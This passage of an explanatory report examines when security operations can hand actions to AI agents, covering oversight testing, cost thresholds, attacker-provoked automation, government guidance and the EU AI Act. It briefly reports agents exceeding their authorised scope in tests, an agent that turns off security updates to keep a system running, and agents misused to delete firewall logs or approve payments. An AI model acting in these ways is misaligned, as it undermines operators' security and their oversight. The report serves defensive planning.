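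Adding a person can also introduce new errors. Lumbroso discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges treated defendants with the same risk score differently along racial lines. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern became visible only in a later statistical study.

Green's argument is about government decisions such as these, and not all of it applies to security. A SOC can stage harmless attacks to test whether its staff notice them, which a real court can't do to a judge with fake defendants. Bono's trial also suggests that how well oversight works depends on its design, since analysts who worked without the agent's verdict caught far more of the malicious emails it had cleared.

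The grid operator could test how well its analysts catch mistakes by adding deliberately wrong requests to their queue, with a safeguard to ensure that approving one has no effect. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. If the analysts caught 9 out of 20 planted mistakes, their true catch rate would probably lie between about a quarter and two thirds. This estimate is rough but much more informative than a policy requiring a person to review every request.

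The operator could use the same method to compare interfaces. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which 12 analysts and 12 students each triaged 16 simulated alerts using four styles of explanation. Two senior analysts had settled the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers measured both accuracy and participants' trust in the system. Measuring both matters because a new display might make analysts more confident without helping them find mistakes.

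If the catch rate is low, the operator could require human approval for fewer decisions. With 20 requests a shift instead of 200, the analyst would have 24 minutes for each and could examine the logs herself. This is largely compatible with Green's proposal, which would require government agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and provide evidence that people can oversee it.

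Planted mistakes, like simulated attacks, cover only what the testers thought of. An analyst who catches most of them may still miss a request that an intruder has made to look routine. But if she misses most of the planted mistakes even when she has fewer requests to review and better evidence, her approval provides little protection, and the operator should take the permission away from the agent instead of telling her to be more careful.

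## Which security tasks can be delegated, and which need human approval?

An AI agent with a given permission may make a serious mistake before anyone notices, but if the organisation removes that permission, a person has to do the work and may do it too late. To decide whether to allow the agent to act alone, the organisation can ask how much harm a wrong action would do, whether anyone could undo it, how many systems it would affect, how easily an attacker could provoke it, and what the organisation would lose by waiting for a person.

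An agent can look up who owns a laptop without human approval, but it should need approval before it wipes a hospital's servers. Containing an intruder is harder to classify, because a delay or a mistake can cause serious harm.

### Advice, approval, supervision and automation

Suppose a retailer's AI agent detects signs that an intruder controls a laptop. If the agent can only give advice, it recommends isolating the laptop, and an analyst isolates it with another tool. With a human in the loop, the agent prepares the command but cannot send it until the analyst approves. With a human on the loop, the agent isolates the laptop at once, and the analyst watches and can reconnect it. Under full automation, nobody watches individual isolations, although the retailer may still limit them, review them later or switch the agent off.

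An agent that only advises is safer than one that acts after human approval, and the two take about the same time. An attacker who takes control of the advising agent can't use it to isolate anything, because it doesn't have permission to. The agent that waits for approval already has that permission, and a flaw in the approval software could let the attacker use it.

The protection a human on the loop provides depends on the action. If the agent wrongly isolates a laptop, the analyst can reconnect it four minutes later with little harm done. But an agent can erase a disk in a few seconds, before the analyst has time to stop it. For actions that are both quick and irreversible, this kind of supervision is hardly better than full automation.

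### When does it pay to act at once?

Let *q* be the probability that an alert is real, W the cost of acting on a false alert, and D the extra loss from waiting for a person when the alert is real. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × W, and waiting has an expected cost of *q* × D. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *q*) × W < *q* × D

which is the same as

*q* > W ÷ (W + D)

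Isolating the retailer's laptop by mistake costs £200 in lost work. Waiting costs £20,000 if there is a real intruder, because he has time to reach other machines. The agent should therefore isolate the laptop if the probability of a real intrusion is above 200 ÷ 20,200, or about 1%, even when the alert is probably false.

The agent could also take the retailer's payment server offline. Doing this by mistake costs £500,000 in lost sales, and waiting during a real attack costs £300,000. The threshold is 500,000 ÷ 800,000, or 62.5%. The agent needs far better evidence than it does for the laptop, because a mistake costs 2,500 times as much while waiting costs 15 times as much.

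D includes only the loss caused by the delay, so it depends on how quickly someone can respond. If the £300,000 builds up evenly over a 30-minute wait, an analyst who answers in five minutes reduces it to £50,000, and the threshold rises to about 91%. If nobody is on duty overnight and the loss would reach £2m by morning, the threshold falls to 20%. It would fall further if few customers shop at night, since a mistaken shutdown would then cost less. The retailer might therefore reasonably require approval during the day and let the agent act alone overnight.

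The formula assumes that the person makes the right decision and that acting at once prevents all of D. People often miss an AI system's mistakes, so waiting is less valuable than the formula implies.

### A detector that is 99% accurate may not be good enough

The probability that an alert is real depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Ndichu and colleagues reported that only 0.01% of alerts were attacks. If the same share of events are attacks, a detector that flags 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other events raises about a hundred false alarms for every real attack. Only about 0.98% of its alerts are real, which is just below the threshold for isolating a laptop.

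If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless events, about 9% of the flagged events would be real, which is more than enough for the laptop but far too low for the payment server. To reach the 62.5% required for the server, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless event in 17,000.

Acting on weak evidence also means that, near the 1% threshold, the agent isolates about 99 innocent employees' laptops for every real intruder it stops. The costs balance only if these mistakes are spread out. Isolating one laptop in a call centre costs £200, but isolating all 300 at once closes the call centre, which probably costs much more than the £60,000 that 300 separate isolations would cost.

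The agent could block the payment server's connection to one unfamiliar foreign address at once, and ask a person whether to take the server offline. This smaller action may remove much of the need to choose between acting immediately and waiting for approval. If a mistaken block would cost £5,000 and a correct one would prevent £200,000 of the loss from waiting, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 2.4%.

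### What if an attacker can fake the alert?

The calculation assumes the retailer can learn *q* from its records. Suppose ten alerts last year were serious enough to justify taking the payment server offline, and eight were real attacks. Then *q* is 80%, which is above the threshold. Acting at once on all ten would have cost £1m for the two mistakes, while waiting would have cost £2.4m across the eight real attacks, so automation looks like the better choice.

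An attacker then works out which traffic triggers the alert and sends it 20 times the following year. If there are again eight real attacks and two ordinary false alarms, *q* falls to 8 in 30, or about 27%. Acting at once now costs £11m, while waiting still costs £2.4m, as long as people recognise the fakes. Acting at once lets the attacker cause 20 outages without breaking into anything, and time them for the busiest shopping days, when W is highest.

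The retailer would presumably turn off the automatic shutdown after it triggered a few times. But that may be what the attacker wanted, because the server would then stay online during a real attack until a person shut it down.

A simple version of this problem is much older than AI. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords to stop attackers from guessing the right one, anyone who knows a customer's username can lock her out.

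The retailer therefore also needs to ask how much damage someone could do by triggering the action as often as possible. If the agent can isolate at most ten laptops an hour, fake alerts can cost about £2,000 an hour. But an attacker could use up that limit with ten fake alerts before breaking into an eleventh laptop, so when the agent reaches the limit, it should urgently call a person rather than simply stop.

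The agent could also require evidence from two sources before taking a disruptive action. An outsider who can put false text in a web server's log may not be able to forge the records of a separate network sensor. But some real attacks leave evidence in only one place, so this requirement would delay the response to them.

### Which arrangement suits which task?

Using all five considerations, the retailer might divide the work as follows.

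| Action | Harm if wrong, and how easy it is to undo | Cost of waiting | What an attacker gains by provoking it | Suitable arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise logs for an analyst | Low if she checks the logs | Low | A misleading summary | Advice |
| Isolate one laptop | Low, easy to undo | High | A brief nuisance | Automatic up to an hourly limit, with a human on the loop |
| Disable an account | Low for most staff, high for administrators | High | A way to lock out a chosen person | Automatic for ordinary accounts, approval for administrators and payroll |
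| Take the payment server offline | Very high, and lost sales may not return | High | An outage | Approval, after a smaller automatic action |
| Restore a server from an old backup | High, and may destroy newer data | Usually low | Lost data and evidence | Approval |
| Attack the intruder's computers | Unknown and irreversible | Low if the retailer can block him | An attack on someone else | Never automatic |

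Closing an alert needs a different calculation, because the main risk is missing an attack. If an analyst's time to read an alert costs £2 and a dismissed attack costs £20,000, automatic closure saves money only when the chance of an attack is below 2 ÷ 20,000, or 0.01%. That is about the average chance across all alerts in the environment that Ndichu and colleagues described. A tool there should therefore close an alert automatically only if it has good evidence that the alert is less likely than average to be an attack.

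Few organisations have enough staff to read every security alert. This may justify closing more alerts automatically, but an organisation that does so should accept that it will miss some attacks. It should not treat alerts as harmless merely because nobody has time to read them.

### What did governments recommend in 2026?

In its May 2026 guidance on AI for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate asked for a person to approve "high impact or state-changing actions" and recommended limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

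Isolating a laptop changes a live system, so the first recommendation seems to require a person's approval each time, while the second seems to let the agent act alone. The most sensible way to reconcile them is to have a person approve a type of action in advance, such as isolating ordinary office laptops during a suspected intrusion, and let the agent carry it out within those limits.

The rest of the guidance supports this reading. The Directorate suggests that AI can carry out several prepared response plans in parallel at machine speed, while people oversee high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, AI should propose containment measures for people to review. AI may also start recovery work, but a person should approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as restoring data to an earlier version. The Directorate is particularly wary of poorly governed connections that let AI act directly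 in systems that must stay available, which would include the payment server.

The Australian Signals Directorate also wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from its Five Eyes intelligence partners, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This guidance covers AI agents in general and is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

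Taken literally, that would exclude much of the work in a SOC, where even the logs can be sensitive. Yet in its guidance on cyber defence, the Directorate expects AI to analyse such data. Perhaps the agencies think strict limits can make a task low-risk, but an organisation could reasonably find it hard to follow both documents.

The joint guidance is most useful on permissions. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to install an update on every device and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the update and deletes the logs, because its own permissions allow it to.

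An agent assigned a seemingly low-risk task, such as installing updates, can do much more than that if it has permission to change any file. An organisation should therefore judge an agent by the worst thing its permissions allow, not by its assigned task. For an update agent, this might mean letting it write only to the folders that hold the software and preventing it from changing the logs.

In another scenario, a purchasing agent has access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to approve payments. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent acting within its permissions. The organisation had checked those permissions only when it installed the agent, so nobody noticed that they had become dangerous as other systems came to depend on the agent.

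An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as long as possible, and which turns off security updates to avoid restarting it. The retailer could prevent this by not letting the agent turn off updates, even if it seems unlikely to try.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on autonomous agents in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it told organisations to decide how much autonomy a system needs before deploying it, and not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model. DIGIT reported that the agency distinguished agents that only make suggestions or do tightly constrained work from those that can make decisions in live systems.

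The NCSC also recommended running agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which resources they can reach. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that an organisation should always be able to stop an agent immediately. This matters more because agents have exceeded their authorised scope in tests. But stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, so being able to stop it is a poor substitute for human approval when an action is irreversible.

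### Can anyone prove that an action is low-risk?

The NCSC is more candid in its advice on defence about what nobody yet knows how to do. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, compared attackers' problems with defenders' in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. Attackers' problems are largely technical, such as whether they can exploit a particular weakness.

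According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a news report on the post, Chismon also argues that attackers can tell more easily than defenders whether they have succeeded. An attacker's program either works or it doesn't, which gives an AI system a clear signal to learn from. Defenders often have no such signal. For example, a quiet week after a firewall change may mean that the change stopped an attack or that nobody attacked.

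Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may do the attacker very little harm, but defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. An update can break the remote access that staff depend on, and a new firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone". He therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

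His framework judges the risk of automating a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The retailer's rule also includes reach and reversibility, and impact and criticality presumably cover most of what the rule calls harm. Predictability is a useful addition because an action that does little harm on average may still be dangerous if its effects vary widely. None of the five factors covers the harm that waiting could do, so an organisation that used only these might leave a laptop connected to an intruder because isolating it carries some risk. The factors also do not explicitly cover how easily an attacker could provoke the action.

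According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person, and Chismon suggests starting with work such as summarising threat intelligence. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, a consultant's commentary on the post, Heaton (2026) describes a safe starting point as advice about a limited set of systems where mistakes are easy to undo.

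Earlier NCSC guidance recommended agents for tasks that are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. But Chismon acknowledges that more research is needed on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. He asks, for example, whether AI could analyse traffic logs and prove that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect.

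For example, if the retailer wants to block an old type of connection, it might search the last 90 days of logs and find that nobody used it. But if an accounting program uses the connection on one day a year, that day has about a 75% chance of falling outside those 90 days. Blocking the connection would seem safe until the program failed at the end of the tax year.

Chismon also asks whether AI could examine a program and show exactly which network connections it could ever make. This would be better than searching logs, which only show what the program has already done. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can answer such questions exactly for every program. A tool could still give a cautious answer by listing every connection the program might make, including some it never will. If the list is correct and the old connection isn't on it, the retailer can block that connection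 without breaking the program. A very long list may not help much.

The NCSC is nevertheless planning for automated action through its Cyber Shield project, which would use AI agents to defend government networks and critical infrastructure. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, system owners would authorise AI to make significant changes in real time, and automated systems would block known malicious web domains across the country.

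A domain block can be undone in seconds and usually does little harm, so it is a good candidate for automation. But attackers sometimes store malware on popular file-sharing sites. If a national system blocked a whole site because of one file, it could disrupt thousands of legitimate organisations, and an attacker could provoke the block by uploading such a file. The system would need a list of domains that it must not block without a person's approval.

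### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A change that looks routine can do enormous damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals and banks suspended some services.

CrowdStrike distributed the update, which contained rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, through its ordinary release process. No AI decision caused the failure, but it is a useful warning about AI agents because the update was fast, had deep access to each computer and went to a very large number of customers at once.

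CrowdStrike's analysis found that the new rules used 21 input values, while the Falcon program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have used and crashed. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too. A checking program should have rejected the update but was itself faulty. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because they did not depend on the 21st value, so their success was little evidence that this one was safe.

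CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to download the fix. Somebody often had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. At 15 minutes a machine, repairing 8.5 million computers this way would take more than two million hours.

Reversibility depends on whether the undo command still works after the mistake. An agent that isolates a laptop should leave one protected connection open so that an analyst can release it remotely. If the agent cuts every connection, someone has to visit the employee, and a mistake that seemed to cost £200 may cost much more if the employee works far from an office.

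Sending the update to fewer computers at first would have helped even more. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have gone without the new rules for an hour, which could matter during a fast-moving attack. For most updates, though, that risk is small compared with the damage a faulty one can do. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive such updates.

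An AI agent can cause the same kind of failure within one organisation. If the retailer's agent mistakes a common accounting program for malware, it may remove the program from every computer before anyone can respond to the first complaint. It could instead remove the program from five computers, check that they still work and then ask a person before continuing.

### Who is responsible for an automated action?

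In *Three Ethical Challenges of Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (2019), Taddeo discussed control, responsibility and skills. People can fairly take responsibility for an AI system only if they have some control over it, and they can use that control only if they know enough about the work to recognise a bad decision.

Official advice is clear that people remain responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that accountability should remain with the human defender. The law firm Osborne Clarke's summary of government advice on agents makes the same point, and the firm's *Regulatory Outlook* says people are also responsible for the consequences of an agent's actions. But this does not settle which person should answer for a particular mistake.

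Under the retailer's rule, responsibility should depend on who made the decision. If an analyst has the time and evidence to judge a request to take the payment server offline, she can be held responsible for approving it. If the agent isolates a laptop under a rule that a manager approved months earlier, the manager should be responsible for the rule, including the estimates of W and D behind it. If a fault in the product causes the agent to ignore the rule, the vendor should be responsible.

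Before anything goes wrong, it would help the retailer to record who granted each permission, what harm they expected from a mistake, and who may withdraw it. If a wrong isolation turns out to cost £2,000 instead of the expected £200, the threshold for isolating a laptop rises from about 1% to 9%, and the person who granted the permission would know that it needs review.

The decision to delegate a security task depends partly on staff skills, because the organisation may have to take the work back. Suppose a retailer's AI agent isolates 200 laptops a week and the retailer stops it after a mistake. Analysts then have to investigate those cases themselves. If they have forgotten how, or the retailer now employs only two of them, managers with the authority to stop the agent may hesitate to do so, even when they think it is behaving dangerously, because the analysts would struggle to do the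 work without it.

### Why automated counter-attack is different

Taddeo also warned that automated counter-attacks could lead to escalation. Unlike most of the actions in the retailer's table, a counter-attack affects somebody else's systems. Intruders commonly work through computers they have taken over, so the machine attacking the retailer may belong to a hospital. If the agent disables it, the hospital loses the use of it and the intruder moves to another machine.

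An attacker could exploit this by attacking the retailer from a competitor's server or a foreign government's computer, so that the retailer's agent strikes back at that machine. Neither victim would necessarily know that a third party had arranged the exchange.

If both sides use automated systems, the conflict could escalate before people understand what has happened. If each response is 1.5 times as strong as the attack before it, the tenth response is about 58 times as strong as the first attack. At one minute per response, that takes ten minutes, and a person on the loop may spend all that time finding out who started it. Real systems need not follow this pattern, but designers risk such escalation when they program software to respond more aggressively each time.

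Automated counter-attack is also hard to justify under this formula. Once the retailer has blocked an intruder's connection, waiting to strike back usually costs it very little. If waiting costs £50,000 and hitting the wrong target could cost £50m, the agent would have to be more than 99.9% certain of its target. The £50m is a guess, because hitting the wrong target could start a conflict between governments, and nobody can reliably estimate what that would cost.

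Many countries also restrict private organisations from striking back. A state may decide it has good reason to disrupt an attacker's systems, but officials with the authority to use force should make that decision, after checking who owns the target and what else depends on it. AI can help them by collecting evidence about the attack, provided it has no permission to launch the response.

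## How does the dispute over trust affect adoption?

Approvals, logs and limits cost money, and an organisation may decide that AI that needs so much supervision isn't worth using. Many policymakers want to prevent this by raising people's trust in AI. The 2019 argument is that policymakers should instead make AI more reliable and easier to control, and that organisations can adopt it without trusting it.

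### Does adoption depend on trust?

In a 2020 policy paper, the European Commission called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI in Europe and named lack of trust as a main obstacle. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023), regulators with such policies try to show that AI is trustworthy so that people will trust it and use it more.

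Taddeo and colleagues accepted that users' trust helps a technology spread, but they objected that trust, as they defined it, means giving up control. Pupillo and colleagues later listed standards for reliability, rather than trustworthiness, among measures that would "ease the adoption of AI in cybersecurity in Europe". They also recommended that public bodies test security requirements when they buy AI, and that certification continue throughout a product's life.

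The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The Commission probably used "trust" to mean a willingness to use AI that meets its rules, which include human oversight. People can trust a product in this sense and keep a way to switch it off. But a government still has to decide whether to judge a standard by how many people it persuades to use AI or by how many failures it prevents.

Suppose a new label persuades 200 firms to buy a malware detector, and each gains £10,000 a year from it, or £2m in total. The label also leads 150 existing customers to stop checking the detector's work, which raises their expected losses by £5,000 each, or £750,000 in total, so the label is still worth having. If 500 customers stopped checking, the added losses would be £2.5m and would outweigh the gains, but officials who counted only sales would record the same success in both cases.

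It is also unclear whether trust leads people to adopt AI. Laux and colleagues report that trust in institutions correlates strongly with people's acceptance of risk, but researchers disagree about which causes the other. If trust comes first, people have to trust the EU's rules before the rules can make them trust AI. If people trust a technology because they already like it, a certificate may change very little.

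More trust does not always help, either. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) associates too much trust with misuse and too little with disuse. A campaign that raises everyone's trust would help firms that undervalue a good detector and harm firms that already rely on it too heavily.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) suggests another way to make adoption acceptable, starting with limits on what the system can change. If a firm caps how many laptops an agent can isolate in an hour, it only has to believe that it could tolerate that many mistakes an hour.

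### Do security staff trust the AI they use?

People can use a tool every day without accepting most of what it produces. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 410 software developers in which even daily users accepted few of an AI system's initial suggestions. The developers may have been sensibly cautious, or the suggestions may have been poor. The result may not carry over fully to security, because developers can run suggested code to see if it works, while a verdict on an alert is harder to check.

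An analyst may also say in a survey that she distrusts her agent, yet approve 198 of its 200 requests because she is busy. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) therefore distinguishes trust, a subjective judgement, from delegation, which researchers can observe in how people hand over control. It cites a review by Gomez and colleagues that found delegation in only a small fraction of the interactions studied. Most research measures how people react to an AI's advice, so it provides little evidence about when they will let an AI act.

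The large surveys of security staff mostly cover AI use and the obstacles to it. The high adoption figures from the World Economic Forum and Crowley, for example, don't measure trust. More than half of the AI users in Crowley's survey had no agreed place for the tools in their team's procedures. That is worrying however much they trusted the tools, because their teams may not have decided who checks the output.

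Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 46% of more than 1,500 security professionals surveyed felt inadequately prepared to defend against AI-driven attacks, compared with 45% a year earlier and 60% in 2024. The figure was 77% in Japan and 21% in Brazil, a gap that may partly reflect how people in different countries answer such questions. Respondents also put "insufficient knowledge or use of AI-driven countermeasures" near the top of their difficulties. Darktrace sells such countermeasures, so it benefits from this finding. These answers do not show whether respondents trust defensive AI, since people can feel unprepared for attacks whether or not they trust it.

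A more useful survey would ask what each team's AI may do without approval, how often staff overrule it, and then whether they trust it. If 60 of 100 teams said they trusted their agent but only 15 of them let it isolate a laptop without approval, a campaign to raise trust would probably address the wrong problem, because the other 45 might be waiting for a better way to undo mistakes.

### What has security AI achieved in use?

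One of the more detailed public accounts of frontier models in defensive use comes from a month-long British government pilot, in which teams scanned their organisations' public code for flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre gave the teams access to the models and let them build their own tools.

One team passed each codebase through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's work. One agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A member of the team then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had the models use the results as leads, reading the code around each one and looking for ways an attacker could combine several flaws. A third team wrote reusable instructions so that different people could search hundreds of services in the same way.

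The model fees came to about £32 for each of the 407 findings. That is cheap, but it excludes staff time, and the Centre did not publish a false-alarm rate. If the agents produced five candidates for every finding, and each took 20 minutes to check, staff would have spent about 680 hours checking them. At £40 an hour, that would cost about £27,000, roughly twice the model fees.

The pilot also had no comparison group. A team of experts given the same month, or conventional scanners alone, might have found many of the same flaws. The organisations already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place. But the Centre reports that the models traced flaws from one service into another, which it says conventional scanners can't do. The code had also passed extensive checks before publication, so finding critical weaknesses in it is fairly good evidence that the models added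 something.

How much AI tools that find software flaws add to security depends on how quickly developers can fix those flaws. Suppose a department finds 100 flaws a month without AI and can fix 150. With AI it finds 400. It fixes 50 more flaws a month than before, but its list of unfixed flaws grows by 250 a month. After six months the list has 1,500 flaws, and an intruder who stole it would know where the department's systems are weak. The department would gain more from AI that helped to write and test repairs, or that ranked flaws by danger.

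Evidence on productivity inside security operations centres comes largely from vendors. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Microsoft researchers used data from live operations and found that adopting generative AI was associated with a 30% fall in the average time to resolve an incident. They acknowledged that they could not establish cause, because early adopters may differ from other organisations in ways the data don't capture. A well-run team, for example, might have become faster without the tools.

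In Bono's randomised trial, analysts who saw an AI agent's phishing verdicts worked about a quarter faster than those who didn't, but they also missed more of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of success. If a tool cuts the average investigation from 60 minutes to 42, a team saves 300 hours over 1,000 incidents, worth £12,000 at £40 an hour. One extra missed attack costing £20,000 would outweigh that saving.

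Darktrace says its product can reduce a large company's billions of signals to as few as 20 incidents that deserve a person's attention. This would be impressive if the 20 included nearly all the real attacks, but picking 20 incidents at random would reduce the workload just as much. A buyer therefore also needs to know which attacks the product missed.

### What does an organisation lose by waiting?

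An organisation that refuses to use AI it can't yet trust may leave a lot of work undone. Suppose a security operations centre receives 3,000 alerts a day and has time to read only 1,000. If it picks those at random and its analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they read about, it catches 30% of all attacks. An AI agent that read every alert but recognised only 60% of the attacks would catch twice as many, although few people would call it reliable.

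The comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because SOCs don't pick alerts at random. If simple rules put 80% of the attacks among the 1,000 alerts that analysts read, the analysts catch 72% of all attacks, and replacing them with the agent would lower that share. But the SOC could keep its analysts on those alerts and give the agent the 2,000 that nobody reads. The agent would catch another 12% of all attacks, for a total of 84%. The SOC would lose little if the agent wrongly dismissed one of these alerts, since nobody would have read it otherwise.

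This is probably the best case for adoption without trust. The agent needs to find enough real attacks to justify the time spent on its false alarms, and the SOC can measure that by reading the alerts it escalates. The danger comes later, when a manager notices the agent doing well and cuts the number of alerts that people read.

An organisation loses less by delaying AI adoption if it has better uses for its money. In 2026 the Australian Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first fix long-neglected basics, such as applying updates, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Companion guidance treated AI as a medium-term step and warned that it could add risk if agencies implemented it badly. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) likewise describes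 effective security controls as the best defence against newly discovered flaws.

In teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*, Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at the security company CybaVerse, says his team commonly finds weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems. He thinks many breaches result from process failures that an AI agent wouldn't flag. A firm that hasn't listed its own computers can't point an agent at the ones it has forgotten. It would probably prevent more intrusions by spending a month on an inventory and stronger logins than by spending that month introducing an agent.

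### Do controls leave defenders too slow?

Attackers can automate without anyone's approval. Darktrace describes ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents scan, break into and move through networks with little human input. Some reported intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access. ITPro reports that Chismon of the NCSC warned that autonomous defence, which has to avoid breaking live systems, "might struggle to keep up" with AI-enabled attacks.

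*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains how the need for supervision affects the contest between attackers and defenders. If AI makes many errors, people have to guide it and review its important outputs, so it can't work much faster or at much greater scale than its supervisors. Reliable AI that works independently could exceed those limits. The need for supervision also limits attackers, but less strictly, because a failed attack usually does them little harm.

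Logs, narrow permissions and an off switch hardly slow an agent, so they do little to widen the gap. Requiring approval slows it much more, as does a long negotiation over whether to allow it at all. An organisation can shorten that negotiation by proposing a more limited agent to its board. Directors who would refuse an agent with access to everything might agree within a week to one that can only isolate ten laptops an hour. That agent would respond to the next intrusion in seconds, while the unrestricted one would still be awaiting approval.

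Defenders can also automate freely where mistakes do no harm. They already attack their own applications before deploying them, and an agent can do this overnight without endangering customers. Similarly, the British pilot was easy to approve because the code was already public, so departments needed little extra review before sharing it with the companies that ran the models.

Some controls favour the attacker. If malware spreads to 300 laptops in ten minutes, an agent limited to ten isolations an hour leaves 290 connected until a person responds. A manager could authorise a higher limit in advance for use when two independent sources show that files are being encrypted. An attacker might forge both signals to shut down the company, but that is harder than forging one. The company has to decide whether a fast malware outbreak or a forged shutdown is more likely, and it should revise the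 limit as attacks get faster.

Little direct evidence shows that giving customers control increases adoption, but vendors evidently expect buyers to want it. When Microsoft released its Perception security agents in November 2026, it let customers set the limits and approve high-impact actions, according to Darktrace, a Microsoft partner. That suggests control helps to sell such products, but it doesn't show that customers who bought them became safer.

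### What do laws and standards ask for?

One purpose of the EU's AI Act, stated in Article 1, is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. But *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. Most of its requirements for high-risk systems concern reliability and control. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and deceptive inputs. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems.

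A company could therefore satisfy the Act's idea of trustworthy AI with a product that its customers rely on but do not trust, in the 2019 sense of those terms. This weakens the complaint that a policy of trustworthy AI must lead people to give up control, although the "trustworthy" label may still lead customers to do so.

These duties will probably not apply to most security AI. The Act treats AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The grid operator's malware classifier would most likely fall outside the category, even though its failure could help an intruder cut off the electricity. A tool that also evaluated employees' behaviour at work might fall into a different high-risk category.

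Laux and colleagues argue that the Act conflates acceptable risk with trustworthiness. They examined the Commission's 2021 proposal, under which a high-risk system could go on sale if its remaining risks were judged "acceptable", in many cases by the developer itself. In their view, an expert may judge a risk acceptable on the day of sale, but trustworthiness depends on how the system and the institution using it behave over time and on whether people can hold them to account, which a single line between acceptable and unacceptable risk cannot show.

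Laux and colleagues' criticism is stronger in security, because a detector that passes its assessment in March may fail in June if attackers have found a way around it. However, they were writing about public institutions, whose decisions citizens often can't escape, whereas a firm that buys a detector can test it and change supplier. The Act also requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale, so its line between acceptable and unacceptable is less final than Laux and colleagues suggest.

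*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the final Act more favourably. High-risk products carry the CE mark, which indicates that they conform to EU rules, and regulators oversee the process behind it. The mark lets people divide the work of checking, so a hospital with no AI specialists can use it as a sign that somebody competent has examined a product. This is reasonable as long as the hospital knows what the examination covered.

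The European standards body ETSI deals more directly with attacks on AI. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal, including human responsibility, a secure supply chain, and appropriate testing and monitoring of the system's behaviour. The standard covers deep neural networks, so a vendor can apply it to a malware classifier or an AI agent. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes the standard's purpose as improving "resilience and trust", but the principles are about protecting the system and keeping people responsible for it. They are close to the 2019 paper's recommendations, except that ETSI does not include in-house development among them.

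Taddeo and colleagues also mentioned international work on the robustness of neural networks, then at an early stage. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published an overview, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, in 2021 and a second part on mathematical proof in 2023. A typical proof shows that no small change to an input can alter the output:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever the distance between x′ and x is at most ε

Here f is the network, x is the original input, x′ is an altered version and ε is the largest change the proof covers. This is a standard for reliability, though guarantees about small changes have limited use against malware.

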